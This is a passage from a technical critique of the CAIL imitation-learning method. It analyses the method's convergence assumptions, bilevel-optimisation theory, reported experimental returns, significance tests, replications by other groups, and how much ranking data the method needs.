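Both theorems require the outer loss to be Lipschitz-smooth. Zhang and colleagues prove that their smoothed ranking loss is, with a constant of $1/(2\epsilon) = 50{,}000$. If that constant were the $L$ of Theorem 1, the learning rate would have to satisfy $\mu \le 2C/50{,}000 = 0.00004\,C$.

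The constant $C$ can't be made large to compensate, because the alignment condition implies that the outer gradient is at least $C$ times as long as the inner gradient. $C$ would have to be between 0.75 and 7.5 at every step of training to cover the learning rates at which CAIL worked in Ant, 0.00003 to 0.0003. This comparison is rough because the experiments used Adam.

The true $L$ is probably much larger. The 50,000 is the loss's curvature with respect to the gap between two learned returns, but Theorem 1 requires the curvature with respect to the network's parameters. For a reward that is linear in its parameters, this is 50,000 times the squared length of the gap's gradient. That squared length is 2 in the two-action example, so $L$ is 100,000. A learned return adds up rewards over 50 or 1,000 steps, so its gradient can be much longer. A gradient length of 10 would give $L$ = 5 million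 and a limit of $0.0000004\,C$.

Choosing $\epsilon = 0.1$ would have reduced the constant to 5. It would also have kept the loss above zero until the better trajectory led by 0.1, so the wide band would have acted as a small margin.

The smoothness assumption fails, however, for the discriminator that Zhang and colleagues use, although they state that typical losses, including AIRL's loss and their ranking loss, meet the assumptions. Their discriminator uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The gradient of such a network jumps when a unit switches on or off, so no finite $L$ exists. The gradient with respect to one layer also grows with the parameters of the other layers, so no fixed $\sigma$ exists unless the parameters are bounded. Smooth units would remove the jumps, but would not fix the problem with Theorem 2.

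### A stationary point is not the best weighting

Even a strong version of Theorem 2 would show only that the weights approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues add that the weights then converge to the optimum if the outer loss is convex in the weights. Every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum.

The outer loss isn't convex in the weights even at the fork. For a fully trained learner with weights $\beta_L$ and $\beta_R$ on the two turns, it equals $\log(4\beta_R/\beta_L)$ as long as that is positive, ignoring the tiny smoothing band. With $\beta_L = 1$, the loss is 0 at $\beta_R = 0.25$ and 2.77 at $\beta_R = 4$. At the midpoint, $\beta_R = 2.125$, it is 2.14, but a convex function could be at most 1.39 there.

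The lack of convexity is harmless here, because the gradient is zero only where the loss is zero. A neural network can lack this property. If all the units in the discriminator's last hidden layer output zero along the ranked trajectories, the learned reward is constant there. Trajectories of equal length then tie, and small changes to the parameters can't separate them. The gradient for the weights is zero, even though the learned reward contains no information about quality. This extreme case fully meets the criterion in Theorem 2.

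Convexity would not be enough to identify the weights either, because a convex function can have many minimisers. The ranking loss does, and at the fork they include the ideal weights and many worse ones. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that the minimiser of the outer loss is $\beta^*$, which they had defined as the weights that maximise the return.

### Guarantees for bilevel optimisation

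Stronger theorems exist for other bilevel problems. Most assume that the inner loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Each value of the outer variable then has exactly one inner solution, which changes smoothly with that variable. The exact hypergradient formula, which contains the inverse $H^{-1}$, therefore applies everywhere, and a method that approximates it well enough reaches a stationary point of the true bilevel problem.

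CAIL's discriminator can't satisfy this assumption. Doubling the parameters that feed into a ReLU unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. The inner loss is therefore constant along a curve of solutions, so $H$ has no inverse there.

*Functional Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning* (2024) avoids this difficulty by treating the inner problem as a search over functions instead of parameters, so two parameter settings that produce the same function count as one solution. Its theorem establishes convergence to a stationary point, up to errors from inexactly solving the inner problem and the auxiliary problem that yields the hypergradient.

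This approach suits half of CAIL's inner problem. With the policy fixed, the discriminator's loss at a state-action pair is convex in the learned reward $f$. At the best discriminator its curvature is

$$\frac{\beta p_d\,p_\pi}{\beta p_d+p_\pi},$$

which is half the pair's weighted share when the policy matches the demonstrations. But the curvature drops to zero as a weight drops to zero. At the fork, the ideal weight on the right turn is zero, so strong convexity fails exactly where the weights ought to end up.

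The policy is harder to handle. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, point out that the expected return is not concave in a policy's parameters, so theories built on strong convexity don't apply to an inner problem that trains a policy. Other theories use the weaker Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2\ge m\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}_{\min}),$$

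for some constant $m>0$. It allows many solutions but requires the gradient to stay large wherever the loss is far from its minimum. Reinforcement learning satisfies a version of this in which $m$ depends on the policy, and Shen and colleagues know of no proof that one $m$ works for all policies.

Their penalty method adds to the outer loss a term $\lambda$ times a measure of how far the policy is from solving the inner problem, then minimises the sum jointly over the outer variable and the policy. It needs no second derivatives. To bring the inner problem within 0.01 of its solution, $\lambda$ has to be on the order of 100. If the penalised problem must also be solved to an accuracy of 0.01, their rate implies on the order of 100,000 iterations, ignoring constants.

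### When the inner problem is a game

Shen and colleagues extend the penalty method to an inner problem with two players whose objectives are exactly opposed, a zero-sum game. For a payoff $J$ that one player lowers and the other raises, the penalty is the Nikaido-Isoda function,

$$\max_{\psi'}J(\phi,\psi')-\min_{\phi'}J(\phi',\psi).$$

If the payoff is 0.3 and one player could raise it to 0.5 by responding perfectly while the other could lower it to 0.1, the function is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. It is zero only at an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy.

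The result closest to CAIL builds on this work and comes from Zheng, King and Lu (2026), *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*. They give an algorithm called PANDA for problems in which an outer variable sets the rewards of a zero-sum game played over many steps. They observe that Shen and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point of the penalised problem, which may not be a stationary point of the original problem. Earlier methods with guarantees for the original problem had to invert a matrix of second derivatives and assumed exact gradients.

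PANDA reaches a stationary point of the original problem using gradients estimated from sampled runs. To bring the average squared gradient of the outer objective down to $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ outer iterations and $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples, up to logarithms. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that means about 100 iterations and a million samples, times unknown constants. These rates match the best known for an inner problem with one policy.

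The proofs rely on restrictive assumptions. The game has finitely many states and actions, and each policy stores a separate number for each state-action pair. Both players get a bonus for randomness, which makes the equilibrium unique, and both must give every action at least a fixed minimum probability. The starting distribution has to cover every state. Zheng and colleagues assume that a weighted sum of the outer objective and the Nikaido-Isoda function satisfies the PŁ condition with one constant throughout.

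The PANDA paper proves a PŁ condition only for the Nikaido-Isoda function and assumes it elsewhere. Even the proven constant can be tiny. For a game with 25 equally likely starting states, a discount factor of 0.99, a randomness bonus of strength 0.1 and a probability of at least 1% for every action, the paper's formula gives $6.4\times10^{-12}$. One of PANDA's step sizes shrinks with the fifth power of a ratio that has such constants in its denominator, so a ratio of 100 means steps on the order of $10^{-10}$. In experiments, PANDA did better than three earlier methods on a random game with five states and on chases across grids of up to 20 by 20 cells.

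CAIL's inner problem would not qualify even with finitely many states. The policy and discriminator do not have exactly opposite objectives. Apart from its term for the demonstrations, the discriminator's objective is to maximise $\log(1-D)$ on the policy's pairs. An opposed policy would minimise that quantity, as in GAIL, but AIRL's policy maximises $\log D-\log(1-D)$. CAIL's weights also act on recorded state-action pairs, whereas PANDA's outer variable changes the rewards that the players collect. Finally, the discriminator assigns a value to every state-action pair, so that value can depend on the policy's action, while PANDA's players each move without seeing the other's action.

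Benechehab and colleagues completely solve one problem of this general type, for Gaussian data with a linear mean. They learn a reward in the outer problem and a model in the inner one. The reward is the negative squared distance from the observed value, scaled by a matrix $U$. The best $U$ is unique and proportional to the inverse of the data's covariance, so the penalty is milder for noisier data. But if the model may use only a single variance for all output dimensions, the best $U$ is no longer unique, and only the sum of its diagonal entries is determined. With two output dimensions, diagonals of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) can be equally good. Since the outer solution can fail to be unique even in a problem this simple, there is little reason to expect a single best setting of 10,000 weights.

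### Guarantees for adversarial imitation with fixed demonstrations

Separate theoretical work covers the inner problem without the weights. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves that for linear quadratic regulators, which are control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, GAIL converges to a unique equilibrium that recovers the best policy and the reward function.

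More recent results allow much more general environments and count how much data the learner needs. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study a learner with $N$ trajectories from one expert and the ability to act in the environment without seeing rewards. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return, on a scale where total reward lies between 0 and 1, the number of demonstrations it needs scales with

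$$\frac{\sigma_E^2\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the expert's return and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. They also prove that no method can improve on the dependence on $\sigma_E^2$ and $\varepsilon$.

The variance matters for demonstrations of mixed quality because a blend of demonstrators behaves like one random expert, even if each demonstrator is deterministic. At the fork, with returns rescaled to 0 and 1, the unweighted blend has a variance of $0.2\times0.8 = 0.16$. Weights of 3 and 0.5 raise it to 0.24, and the ideal weights reduce it to zero. With an accuracy of 0.1, the factor $\sigma_E^2/\varepsilon^2$ is 16 for the unweighted blend, 24 with weights of 3 and 0.5, and 0 with the ideal weights, where only smaller terms remain. Improving the weights can therefore make the blend harder to imitate before it makes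 it easier.

Zhou and colleagues prove a faster rate, $1/N$, which holds even for a stochastic expert, with a further error proportional to $1/K$ after $K$ runs in the environment. They measure the error on an objective that includes penalties on the reward and the policy, and they caution that the rate doesn't carry over directly to the plain difference in return. With a stochastic expert, reducing that difference to $\varepsilon$ can require a number of demonstrations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

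With the weights frozen, results like these could plausibly be adapted to show that CAIL's inner learner comes close to the return of the weighted blend, with extra error when the weights are uneven. But the algorithms differ from the one CAIL runs. In every round, Li and colleagues' algorithm finds the best combination of a policy and a model of the environment among all those consistent with the data so far, and it assumes that the true reward and dynamics are among the candidates. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm gives the policy a bonus for visiting states where its value estimates are uncertain, and returns a random choice among the $K$ policies it produced. CAIL uses PPO with small neural networks, without the joint search over policies and models or the uncertainty bonus.

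### The missing theorem

No published theorem appears to cover adversarial imitation in which the confidence weights on demonstrations change while the learner trains. Even if the networks finished training after each change in those weights, the existing results would not apply, because they rest on several conditions that CAIL's inner problem breaks.

| Assumption | Who uses it | CAIL's situation |
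|---|---|---|
| A single inner solution for each outer setting | Methods based on $H^{-1}$ | A continuum of equivalent discriminators |
| Finitely many states and actions | Shen and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues | Continuous joint angles and speeds |
| Two players with opposite objectives | Shen and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues | AIRL's objectives are not opposite |
| A twice-differentiable outer objective | Zheng and colleagues | The ranking loss's second derivative jumps between 0 and 50,000 |
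| The true reward and dynamics among the candidates | Li and colleagues | No model of the dynamics |
| Demonstrations from one fixed expert policy | Li and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues | The weights change the target throughout training |

A smoother ranking loss, such as T-REX's likelihood loss, would remove the jump in the second derivative. GAIL's policy and discriminator have opposite objectives, but a fully trained discriminator provides no reward to use for ranking. A learner in the style of Zhou and colleagues, which trains the reward and the policy on one shared objective, might satisfy both requirements, but nobody seems to have combined one with learned weights. The simpler literature has gaps too. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that most analyses of bilevel reinforcement learning assume an inner problem without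 constraints, such as safety limits on a robot.

With few enough weights, exhaustive search comes with a guarantee. Suppose the learner knows which of CAIL's five policies produced each demonstration and gives each policy a share of the total weight in steps of 10%. There are 1,001 ways to do this. Training a separate imitation learner on each and keeping the one with the lowest outer loss necessarily finds the best of the 1,001, with no assumptions about convexity. At CAIL's 21 minutes per run in Reacher, this would take one processor 15 days, and in Ant it would take more than six months. Many of the mixtures would probably tie at an outer loss of zero.

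## What the experiments measured

The convergence theorems barely constrain the weights, so the evidence that CAIL works comes from experiments. Zhang and colleagues compared it with seven other methods on four tasks, and at least two other groups have run it since.

### The tasks and the demonstrations

In Reacher, a two-link arm has 50 steps to reach a target, and at every step it loses points for energy use and for distance from the target. In Ant, a run lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the robot gains points for running fast in one direction and loses them for energy use. In the other two tasks, an arm picks up a bottle, carries it past an obstacle and sets it on a platform. One task uses a simulated Franka Panda arm and the other a real UR5e. Every step has a small penalty that depends on the arm's speed and the bottle's distance from the platform. If the arm drops the bottle or moves the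 obstacle, it loses 2,000 points and the run ends.

Each task had 200 demonstrations, ten of them ranked. For Reacher and Ant, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward, saved four versions during training and one at the end, and collected a fifth of the demonstrations from each. The worst demonstrations were worse than random behaviour. The arm demonstrations were hand-crafted, and their quality varied continuously from near-optimal paths through long detours to collisions.

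These collections only approximate what people of varying skill would record. The weak agents in Reacher, for example, spin around the centre without reaching the target, a mistake a person is unlikely to make. The rankings also contain no errors because they follow the true returns.

The learned return can favour short runs, as an earlier section explained, but run length probably did not affect the order of the Ant demonstrations. They contain 200,000 steps in total, so if that figure is exact, all 200 runs lasted the full 1,000 steps.

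### What the other methods had to work with

GAIL and AIRL trained on the whole collection without weights. T-REX received the same ten ranked trajectories as CAIL, while D-REX and SSRR generated their own rankings. Zhang and colleagues gave 2IWIL and IC-GAIL confidence scores spaced evenly from 1 for the best ranked trajectory to 0 for the worst. They also rebuilt 2IWIL on AIRL to match CAIL's inner learner.

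2IWIL treats a score as the probability that a step came from the optimal policy, and evenly spaced scores are poor estimates of that probability. Suppose the ten ranked trajectories in Ant include two from each policy. The two from the best policy get scores of 1 and 0.89, and the two from the second-best policy get 0.78 and 0.67, when their scores should be close to zero. If 2IWIL extended these scores perfectly to the other 190 demonstrations, it would put only 38% of the total weight on the best policy.

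Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and attribute the weak results of 2IWIL and IC-GAIL to the uneven gaps between neighbouring demonstrations. Their comparison is fair for someone who has only a ranking, but it doesn't show how CAIL compares with 2IWIL when 2IWIL has proper labels.

### Returns and success rates

The table gives each trained method's mean return and the standard deviation across training runs. For the robot arms, it also gives the number of successes in 100 trials. The oracle value is the return of the optimal demonstrations. The success counts come from the appendix of *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*.

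| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm | Success, simulated | Success, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | −7.8 ± 1.5 | 3,826 ± 940 | −63 ± 51 | −34 ± 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 ± 3.8 | 3,474 ± 272 | −121 ± 123 | −52 ± 7 | 100% | 83% |
| AIRL | −25.9 ± 2.3 | 3,016 ± 1,029 | −237 ± 230 | −598 ± 752 | 87% | 33% |
| IC-GAIL | −55.4 ± 5.0 | 1,526 ± 748 | −350 ± 343 | −550 ± 658 | 81% | 7% |
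| GAIL | −60.9 ± 3.3 | 998 ± 388 | −528 ± 452 | −533 ± 664 | 31% | 20% |
| T-REX | −66.4 ± 21.3 | −1,868 ± 318 | −1,934 ± 381 | −2,004 ± 33 | 0% | 0% |
| SSRR | −70.0 ± 14.7 | −105 ± 211 | −2,078 ± 59 | −2,154 ± 168 | 0% | 0% |
| D-REX | −78.1 ± 14.9 | −2,468 ± 135 | −1,817 ± 482 | −1,538 ± 703 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35 | −31 | | |

CAIL had the highest mean return on every task. AIRL is CAIL with equal weights, so the difference between their returns is the best measure of what the learned weights add. This difference is 84% of the gap between AIRL and the oracle in Reacher, 46% in Ant, 86% on the simulated arm and 99% on the real one.

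In the three simulated tasks, however, the choice of inner learner mattered more than the weights. Switching from GAIL to AIRL gained 35 points in Reacher, and adding CAIL's weights gained another 18. In Ant, the two gains were 2,018 and 810. This helps explain why IC-GAIL, which builds on GAIL, did so much worse than 2IWIL. In Reacher, IC-GAIL and 2IWIL each beat their own unweighted learner by no more than 6 points.

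The large difference between GAIL and AIRL is surprising, since in theory both converge to the same mixture of the demonstrators' behavior. Fu and colleagues found little difference between them with expert demonstrations. Jung, Lee and Yoon (2024), in *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained both on 100 expert steps in each of three simulated tasks, and GAIL did better in all three, scoring 4,198 to AIRL's 3,923 in Ant. Zhang and colleagues may therefore have tuned GAIL poorly, in which case their table exaggerates CAIL's advantage over GAIL and probably over IC-GAIL.

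On the arms, the return depends mostly on how often a run incurs the 2,000-point penalty. 2IWIL failed in 17 of 100 trials on the real arm, yet its mean return was only −52. One penalty in 100 trials would lower the mean by 20, so if the two figures describe similar runs, nearly all its failures were runs that never reached the platform but did no damage. AIRL failed 67 times, and its mean of −598 implies at most about 30 penalties. Discounting could make some penalties count for less, but SSRR's mean of −2,154 suggests that it has little effect. On the simulated arm, 2IWIL succeeded as often as CAIL but took longer detours, so the difference between them shows only in the returns.

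CAIL succeeded in all 100 trials on the real arm, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. This calculation assumes the trials are independent, which they would not be if a few trained policies produced all of them.

### The significance tests

For each task, Zhang and colleagues tested whether CAIL's mean return exceeded that of what they call the closest baseline, using a one-sided t-test.

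| Task | Baseline tested | p-value | Baseline with the nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | T-REX | 0.0000054 | 2IWIL |
| Ant | 2IWIL | 0.14 | 2IWIL |
| Simulated arm | 2IWIL | 0.097 | 2IWIL |
| Real arm | AIRL | 0.021 | 2IWIL |

Only the results for Reacher and the real arm are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and the choice of baselines for these two tests looks like a mistake. The Reacher test compares CAIL with T-REX, which came sixth of the eight methods and 59 points behind CAIL, while 2IWIL was 15 points behind. The real-arm test compares CAIL with AIRL, which was 563 points behind, while 2IWIL was only 18 points behind.

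"Closest" probably means the baseline with the largest p-value. A t-test that allows unequal variances, applied to the published means and standard deviations with ten runs per method, reproduces all four p-values. It also gives a smaller p-value for 2IWIL than for T-REX in Reacher, and a smaller one for 2IWIL than for AIRL on the real arm, because 2IWIL's returns varied much less. The wording is misleading, but this choice makes the test stricter, since if CAIL passes against the baseline with the largest p-value, it passes against all the others. The same calculation shows that 2IWIL is the only baseline CAIL does not beat at the 0.05 level in Ant and on the simulated arm.

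The appendix states that each algorithm was trained ten times with different random seeds, but its descriptions of the individual tasks give five runs each. With five runs and the same means and standard deviations, the p-value on the real arm would be about 0.085, and only the Reacher result would be statistically significant. The p-values calculated with ten runs match the published ones, which suggests that ten is correct.

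On the real arm, however, ten runs of each of the eight methods would have taken about 130 days at CAIL's 39 hours per run, unless the other methods were much faster or several runs could proceed at once.

The t-test is also unreliable here because it uses only ten values, and they must be very skewed. AIRL's returns on the real arm average −598 with a standard deviation of 752, but no run is likely to do much better than the oracle's −31, so some runs must be far below the others.

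In Ant, CAIL's average return is 352 points higher than 2IWIL's, but CAIL's standard deviation is 940. If CAIL's returns were roughly normally distributed, about a third of its training runs would have ended below 2IWIL's average. Someone who could train only one policy in Ant might reasonably have preferred 2IWIL, which varied much less.

### What the returns suggest about the weights

Jung and colleagues collected their own demonstrations with CAIL's published code and listed the returns of the five Ant policies. Their best policy earned 4,787.23, the same as Zhang and colleagues' oracle, so the other four may well match too. If so, the listed returns let us calculate what a given set of weights should earn, because the return of a blend is the weighted average of the demonstrators' returns.

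| Return of the policy | Share with equal weights | Share with evenly spaced scores | Share with weights of 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,787 | 20% | 38% | 40% |
| 3,740 | 20% | 29% | 30% |
| 2,947 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2,115 | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 789 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| **Return of the blend** | **2,876** | **3,731** | **3,838** |
| **Measured** | **3,016 (AIRL)** | **3,474 (2IWIL)** | **3,826 (CAIL)** |

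AIRL came close to the predicted average of the demonstrators, and 2IWIL fell somewhat short of its prediction. The last column is only an illustration, because its weights were chosen to match CAIL's return and other weights could give the same result. Still, it shows that a modest preference for better demonstrations is enough to explain CAIL's score in Ant. The ideal weights, 5 on the best policy and 0 on the rest, would have given a score almost 1,000 points higher. That shortfall would be expected if the ranking loss stops changing the weights once the trajectories are in order, but CAIL's returns vary widely, so the evidence is weak.

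The result in Reacher requires a stronger preference for the best policy. If AIRL's return of −25.9 is the average of the five policies there, the four weaker ones average about −31. A blend would then have to put 87% of its weight on the best policy, with the rest split evenly among the other four, to match CAIL's return of −7.8. That percentage would be lower if one or two of the weaker policies were nearly as good as the best.

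Zhang and colleagues plot the average weights for the five policies on an axis from 0 to 2. This plot can't confirm either estimate, because it isn't labeled with the task and shows the weights before rescaling.

### Changing the mixture

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of demonstration quality on Reacher in two ways. In one test, they kept 20% of the demonstrations optimal, drew the other 80% from a single weaker policy, and varied how weak that policy was. In the other, they varied the share of optimal demonstrations. CAIL matched or beat the other methods throughout, while the others did much worse at certain quality levels. The paper presents these results as plots, without p-values.

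They also removed the optimal demonstrations from the Ant collection and trained on the rest. CAIL again had the highest return, and the largest p-value in its comparisons with the other methods was 0.0067, against 2IWIL. This is much stronger evidence of a difference between the two methods than in the full Ant collection, where the p-value was 0.14.

AIRL's return in this test rose at first, then fell back to the average of the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues explain that the demonstrations include some good steps, which help early in training, before the learner picks up the bad ones too. Final returns therefore understate AIRL's peak performance, although nobody could have known when to stop training without access to the true reward.

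CAIL could have beaten the other methods in this test without combining good steps from different demonstrators. If the four remaining policies are the ones Jung and colleagues list, their returns average 2,398 and the highest is 3,740. A learner that gave most of the weight to the best policy could beat AIRL by a wide margin, and only a return clearly above 3,740 would suggest that CAIL had improved on every demonstrator. In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues give no final return for this test and compare CAIL only with the other methods.

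### Sensitivity to the learning rates

CAIL has two learning rates, α for the confidence weights and μ for the networks. In Ant, its results got worse outside the stable ranges already given for these rates, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that both need tuning.

The tenfold range for μ is fairly narrow, and changing μ affects the policy, the discriminator and the weight gradient together. The range for α covers a factor of 100,000, so users are unlikely to need to search carefully for a good value. However, CAIL becomes AIRL as α approaches zero, so the return at very small α should be close to AIRL's 3,016. A better choice of α in Ant would then add only about 800 points, which is less than the variation between individual training runs.

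The sensitivity tests cover only Ant and these two settings. The appendix of *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* describes no similar search for the other methods. If CAIL was tuned on these tasks and the others were not, part of its lead would come from the tuning.

### Tests by other groups

Jung and colleagues studied how adversarial imitation performs with very little data. They tested CAIL alongside their own method, which adds training signals that teach the networks to represent states and actions better. Each of the five simulated movement tasks had 100 demonstrated state-action pairs, except the two simplest, which had 20. Optimal steps made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the data. CAIL's original Ant experiment used 200,000 steps, 2,000 times as many as the 100 pairs in Jung and colleagues' larger datasets.

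In their appendix, Jung and colleagues report that CAIL was not "superior to 2IWIL or RIL-CO" on any task with few imperfect demonstrations. RIL-CO assumes that most demonstrations are optimal and trains its discriminator with a loss that tolerates wrong labels. Given this result, they built their own method for mixed data on 2IWIL instead of CAIL. They plot CAIL's results from three runs per setting but give no table of numbers.

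The claim is hard to reconcile with their Ant results, where they report that their method had average improvements of 288% over 2IWIL and 208% over CAIL. The smaller improvement over CAIL means that CAIL beat 2IWIL in at least one Ant setting. If the percentages compare average returns, CAIL's average was about 26% higher than 2IWIL's. The claim and the results are compatible if the claim means only that CAIL was never better than both rivals at once.

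Jung and colleagues offer two explanations for CAIL's poor performance. The first is that updating the weights and the policy together makes training unstable, which is consistent with the large variation between CAIL's runs in Zhang and colleagues' Ant experiment. The second is that CAIL relies on full trajectories to estimate the weight of each step. This seems likely to matter here because 100 pairs are a tenth of one Ant run, and ranking such short fragments gives little information about which behaviour leads to a high return.

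Jung and colleagues gave 2IWIL confidence labels for 40% of the pairs, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave it scores constructed from a ranking. The better labels could explain some of 2IWIL's improvement relative to CAIL.

The weights were probably not the main problem with so little data. With 25 optimal and 75 non-optimal steps in Ant, 2IWIL's return was only 478. Imitating that mixture perfectly without weights would have given about 3,000, assuming the four weaker policies contributed equally. Adding Jung and colleagues' representation training to 2IWIL raised its return to 3,765 on the same data. Their experiment is good evidence against using CAIL with a hundred steps of data, but weak evidence about how it performs on datasets of the size it was designed for.

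Liu and colleagues also ran CAIL in their 2025 paper on PN-GAIL, in Ant and in Pendulum, a simple task of swinging a pendulum upright. Their Ant demonstrations came with confidence scores but were not organised as trajectories, so they built rankings from the scores. Zhang and colleagues did the reverse for 2IWIL, and Liu and colleagues' conversion could put CAIL at a disadvantage in the same way. They report the results in an appendix and draw no conclusion about CAIL in the body of the paper, where the main comparison covers GAIL, 2IWIL, IC-GAIL and WGAIL on six tasks.

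In *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Du and Xu (2023) independently tested T-REX, D-REX, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, all of which CAIL was compared with, on mixtures of demonstrations from one optimal policy and three weaker ones. They did not test CAIL. T-REX and D-REX both had negative returns in Ant, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' table. In two other tasks, with demonstrations from partly trained agents, the better of these two methods came within 15% of GAIL. The failure of ranking-based methods in CAIL's experiments may therefore be partly due to the choice of tasks.

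2IWIL and IC-GAIL scored within about a quarter of each other on every task Wang and colleagues tried, and neither was consistently better. In Zhang and colleagues' Ant experiment, IC-GAIL scored less than half as much as 2IWIL, most likely because 2IWIL had been rebuilt on AIRL while IC-GAIL still used GAIL.

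## How much ranking data the method needs

In the experiments so far, CAIL used rankings for ten of the 200 trajectories. Zhang and colleagues varied this number in Reacher from two to all 200, and CAIL's return hardly changed. Two ranked trajectories give only one comparison, so either that is enough to set the weights or the ranking contributes little to the result.

### Ranking between 1% and 100% of the demonstrations

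The appendix of *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* gives the mean return and standard deviation for the four methods that use rankings or scores. The table adds the number of ranked trajectories at each ratio and the number of pairs they form.

| Share ranked | Trajectories | Pairs | CAIL | 2IWIL | IC-GAIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1 | −8.0 ± 2.4 | −33.5 ± 4.9 | −56.4 ± 10.1 | −83.7 ± 18.6 |
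| 2% | 4 | 6 | −8.7 ± 3.6 | −34.4 ± 3.2 | −53.7 ± 4.0 | −85.8 ± 15.3 |
| 5% | 10 | 45 | −7.3 ± 2.0 | −23.3 ± 4.1 | −61.0 ± 5.0 | −82.3 ± 10.2 |
| 10% | 20 | 190 | −8.1 ± 2.9 | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −54.1 ± 6.0 | −73.2 ± 21.6 |
| 20% | 40 | 780 | −7.1 ± 1.7 | −24.5 ± 3.0 | −58.8 ± 3.4 | −91.8 ± 15.4 |
| 50% | 100 | 4,950 | −7.5 ± 2.3 | −30.0 ± 2.7 | −44.6 ± 8.3 | −38.6 ± 35.8 |
| 100% | 200 | 19,900 | −7.8 ± 3.0 | −25.2 ± 6.9 | −57.1 ± 3.7 | −27.2 ± 37.2 |

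CAIL's seven means span 1.6 points, less than the standard deviation of any of them. Even with all 200 trajectories ranked, CAIL stays 3.5 points short of the optimal demonstrations (−4.3), so a shortage of labels does not explain that gap.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that T-REX needs far more data than CAIL. It did in this test, but the comparison is uneven because, with two ranked trajectories, T-REX trains its reward on 100 recorded steps, while CAIL also imitates the other 9,900. Unweighted AIRL, which uses no rankings, scored −25.9 in the main experiment, slightly better than T-REX with every trajectory ranked.

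T-REX doesn't always need hundreds of rankings either. Brown and colleagues gave it 12 ranked demonstrations (66 comparisons) for each of eight Atari games, and it beat the best demonstration in seven. They trained it on thousands of pairs of short snippets cut from those demonstrations. Their locomotion tests used 50-step snippets, as long as an entire Reacher run. If Zhang and colleagues kept that setting, the Reacher runs couldn't be cut into shorter snippets, and T-REX lost most of its training examples.

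### Counting bits

A single comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most 1 bit of information. A complete order of $n$ trajectories is one of $n!$ possibilities, so it carries at most $\log_2 n!$ bits. This limit is 21.8 bits for ten trajectories and about 1,245 bits for all 200. Reacher has 10,000 weights, so the usual ranked set of ten trajectories supplies at most about 0.002 bits per weight.

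Giving each of the five demonstrating policies one weight would make the problem much smaller, but one comparison would still not be enough. Ordering five policies takes up to 6.9 bits, and picking the best takes 2.3 bits.

These counts cover only the ranking answers. If the ranked trajectories were picked for their quality, that choice would add information. Zhang and colleagues don't state how they chose theirs.

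### How one comparison could still help

CAIL gets more from each comparison partly because all state-action pairs share the discriminator's parameters. A demonstrated step gains weight if it resembles the better of the two ranked runs more than the worse one, so a single comparison raises or lowers nearly every weight. Whether these changes are right depends on whether the difference between the two ranked runs also separates good from bad runs elsewhere. In Reacher it plausibly does, because the optimal runs head for the target while many poor ones spin around the centre.

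The inner loss trains on all 10,000 demonstrated pairs and ties the learned reward to how often the demonstrators took each action. The ranking therefore only has to shift the balance between behaviours the inner learner already represents, not determine a reward from scratch.

Both mechanisms still need a useful comparison. If Zhang and colleagues drew the two trajectories at random, there was a 64% chance that neither came from the optimal policy and a 20% chance that both came from the same policy. If the learned reward already ranks the pair correctly, the outer loss has no gradient, so the weights stay equal and CAIL behaves like AIRL.

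If the reported standard deviation of 2.4 describes the spread between training runs, it is unlikely that any run ended up as plain AIRL. If ten runs averaged −8.0 and one of them had ended at AIRL's −25.9, the standard deviation would have been at least 6. Avoiding that outcome in every run would take a lot of luck with randomly drawn pairs, so explanations in which the labels play no part are worth testing.

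### Control runs

At least three explanations fit the flat results. The ranking may guide the weights, as Zhang and colleagues intend. Changing the weights during training may help by itself, for instance by keeping the discriminator from settling too early. CAIL's code may also differ from the AIRL baseline in other ways, such as better-tuned learning rates. Zhang and colleagues report no runs that shuffle or reverse the ranking, and none that update the weights without labels.

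Four controls would distinguish these explanations. The table gives the returns each explanation predicts with two ranked trajectories, using −8 for CAIL and −26 for AIRL.

| Control run | Ranking steers the weights | Any weight changes help | Code or tuning differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL's code with the weights frozen at 1 | −26 | −26 | −8 |
| Reversed ranking | −26 or worse | −8 | −8 |
| Random ranking, redrawn for each run | −8 in about half the runs, −26 or worse in the rest | −8 | −8 |
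| Random weight changes, no ranking | About −26 | −8 | −8 |

If the ranking guides the weights, reversing it should never help. At the earlier fork, a reversed label would rank the novice's right turn first. Equal weights already produce that order, so the weights would not change and the learner would copy the mixture. Where a reversed label contradicts the learned order, it would shift weight towards the worse demonstrators.

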